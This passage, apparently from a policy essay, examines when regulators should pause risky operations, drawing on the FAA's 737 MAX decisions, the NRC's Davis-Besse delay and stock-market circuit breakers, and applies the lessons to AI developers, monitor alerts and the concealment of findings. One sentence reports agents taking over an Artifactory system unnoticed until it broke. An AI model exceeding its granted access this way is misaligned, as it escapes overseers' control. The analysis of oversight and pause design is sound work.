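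The estimate also depended on the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. If one in ten had failed instead of one in 100, the stricter allowance would have lasted less than a week. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption, because in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft. FAA guidance allows four seconds. One slow test cannot establish how often airline pilots would fail, but the FAA could consider it only if it knew about it, and Boeing found no record of having shared the result.

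Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, defended its decision to rely on the directive. "Immediate aggressive action was being taken," he told Congress, according to Aerospace America. The directive was a form of containment, but it depended on pilots and did not mention MCAS. The committee could not establish which FAA leaders knew about the risk estimate. The agency's head of aviation safety told committee staff he was not familiar with the details.

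After the second Boeing 737 Max crash, engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the aircraft because the two accidents looked alike. One engineer's unfinished estimate implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to an inspector general's investigation covered in West Hawaii Today's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). Managers had not reviewed the estimate because it lacked detailed flight data. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* reports that the FAA grounded the fleet three days after the crash, later than any other major regulator.

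At that level of risk, three days of flying carried a 1.4% chance of a third crash. With about 190 deaths per crash, that is nearly three expected deaths, almost all of the ordinary allowance. An official who thought the engineer had estimated twice the true risk should still have grounded the fleet at once, because even half the estimated risk would have used up the stricter allowance in those three days.

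The FAA did not need to wait for a complete calculation. Its process lets officials who find an urgent danger in a quick review act first and finish the analysis later, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The National Academies also warn that most of the risk assessment method's inputs have no estimate of uncertainty, which may mislead decision-makers. Comparing a risk estimate with a limit gives a clear result only when the estimate's whole range of uncertainty lies on one side of the limit. At the time of the evaluation, the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method.

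The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and the agency agreed, according to HSToday.

### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, regulators had a risk estimate that left out the most serious danger. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was worried about cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. The NRC asked operators to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. Inspection required shutting down the reactor, and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March.

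NRC staff drafted an immediately effective order to shut the plant by 31 December, according to Travers's memo to the commissioners, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that FirstEnergy then offered to shut down by 16 February, lower the reactor's temperature slightly and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order. GAO also reports that one NRC official thought the measures were "window dressing", and that the agency later learned the operator would have other duties.

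On 7 March 2002, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid. Boric acid from the leaking coolant had eaten through the 6-inch steel down to a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking, but it held. The plant did not get permission to restart until March 2004.

The NRC had put the chance of a nozzle failure at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Together, these give a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. For the extra seven weeks, the NRC estimated the chance at about 1 in 200,000, ten times the limit in its guidance for relaxing a plant's technical requirements. Officials replied that the risk was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks elsewhere.

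On these figures, the pause rule would have favoured waiting. If the earlier shutdown had cost $10 million, it would have been worthwhile only if an accident would do more than $2 trillion of harm. But the estimate ignored corrosion, because staff believed escaping coolant would turn to steam and leave harmless deposits. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too uncertain to be of much value. A formula that omits the most important danger can still make a decision look well founded.

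The NRC also believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breach of the plant's licence, but it could not get that proof without a shutdown. GAO called this a "Catch-22". A pause can provide evidence as well as prevent failures, and the simple rule counts only the failures prevented. OpenAI's responders discovered only after Artifactory had broken down that agents had taken it over. In both cases the evidence was hard to get while the system kept running.

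An earlier deadline had received too little attention. In a 1994 memo, the NRC accepted that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but concluded that the lid would stay sound for at least six to nine years and that the problem was not urgent. That period would have started when a leak began, and nobody at Davis-Besse had established when that was. Inspectors saw acid deposits there but did not recognise their importance, and the NRC inspected the plant less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer.

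People still disagree about why the NRC accepted the delay. ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reports that the agency's inspector general concluded that staff had been concerned largely about the cost to FirstEnergy. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, replied for the commissioners that one of the inspector general's five findings was partly correct and that the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO could not settle the matter because the NRC had kept no record of the key meetings and took a year to explain its decision. The NRC (2004) also complained that GAO's account lacked balance and rejected GAO's recommendation to write guidance on when to shut down a plant.

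### Stock-market trading halts

Stock exchanges leave much less to discretion. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the session. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. No one has to decide whether the fall is justified before trading stops, and traders know when it will resume.

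A halt gives traders time to check their information and raise money. But traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, which economists call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that this early selling could make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*.

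The evidence from actual halts is mixed. The American stock market fell to the 7% limit on four days in March 2020 but did not reach 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. However, its members helped to run the system they were assessing, and nobody can observe how the same four days would have gone without halts.

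China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days. The second time, its loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of reopening, and the authorities then suspended the system. This fits the magnet effect, although investors were already nervous and might have sold anyway. The two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly.

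An AI developer that saw a compulsory pause coming might likewise rush to finish a training run or release a model early. A regulator could reduce that temptation by keeping the first pause short and unannounced. But a trading halt only has to give people time to think, whereas an AI developer may need to repair something before it restarts.

### Irreversible harm, false alarms and hidden findings

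The simple rule treats a certain loss of 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing 100,000 as equally bad. Most people would disagree if the larger loss meant many deaths or were irreversible. A developer can usually make up for a lost month, but it can't recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them. One answer is an absolute limit, like the FAA's for individual passengers, that applies however much loss the stop would cause. Pauses can do lasting harm too, for example if a hospital depends on the model.

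False alarms waste time, and people who have seen many of them may stop responding. At a hypothetical company, monitors produce 10 strong alerts a month, 20% of them true, and 90 weak alerts, 2% of them true.

| Policy | Real dangers among the alerts | Share of alerts staff act on | Dangers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send staff only the strong alerts | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Send staff all the alerts | 3.8 | 40% | 1.5 |

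Sending everything would nearly double the number of real dangers that reach the staff, yet the staff would stop fewer of them. This result depends on the invented response rates, and the second policy would do better if staff acted on at least half the alerts. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how staff respond as well as how many dangers a monitor detects. The company could also handle weak alerts another way, for instance by automatically restricting an agent's permissions while letting the rest of its work continue.

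Developers may also hide findings, or avoid looking for them, if a finding leads to an expensive pause, just as banks near a capital threshold may put off recording losses. Suppose a pause would cost the developer $5 million and the regulator would discover one concealed finding in ten. The fine would have to exceed $50 million for hiding a finding to cost more, on average, than reporting it. If the first pause lasted only three days and cost $500,000, a fine of just over $5 million would be enough. Short first pauses and frequent outside checks both weaken the incentive to hide findings, although a developer might still fear that a short pause would lead to a long one.

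### How the five views would set the numbers

People who accept the same rule can still disagree about what to put into it.

| View | Choice of inputs | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic consequences | Agree on the break-even probability in advance | Pause whenever *p* exceeds 0.1 |
| Supervisors' judgement | Estimate every input afresh for each finding | Pause even at 0.05 if failure looks three times as likely as usual |
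| Faster reporting | Compare the harm with the cost of a notice, say 0.1 | Report above 0.02 if a warning would prevent a tenth of the harm |
| Continuous review | Update *p* and *r* as the system changes | Shorten the deadline from 2 months to 1.7 if *r* is doubling |
| Compulsory pauses | Count the harm to everyone, not just to the developer | Pause above 0.1, even if the developer would rather continue |

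The last row matters most when other people would suffer most of the harm. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of it, its own *H* would be 100. Its expected harm could not exceed the cost of a pause even if the finding were certainly true, so it could calculate correctly and still refuse to stop. This is a strong argument for giving an outsider the proposed shutdown powers, but an official who bears none of the cost may order too many pauses.

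Supporters of automatic consequences would point to Davis-Besse, where the NRC's risk estimate kept changing while the agency negotiated with the plant's owner. Setting an acceptable level of risk beforehand would have made it harder to excuse an estimate ten times that level, though the estimate would still have left out corrosion.

The 737 MAX gives some support to each of the other views. Engineers in Seattle recognised the similarity between the crashes before anyone had finished a calculation, which favours judgement. However, the senior officials who overruled them were also using judgement. A duty to report Boeing's simulator test might have corrected the assumption about pilots. A continuous review would have shown that the fleet was growing, by more than 60% between the two accidents, and that the risk of a crash somewhere was growing with it. Regulators abroad, who had less reason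 to protect an American manufacturer, grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.
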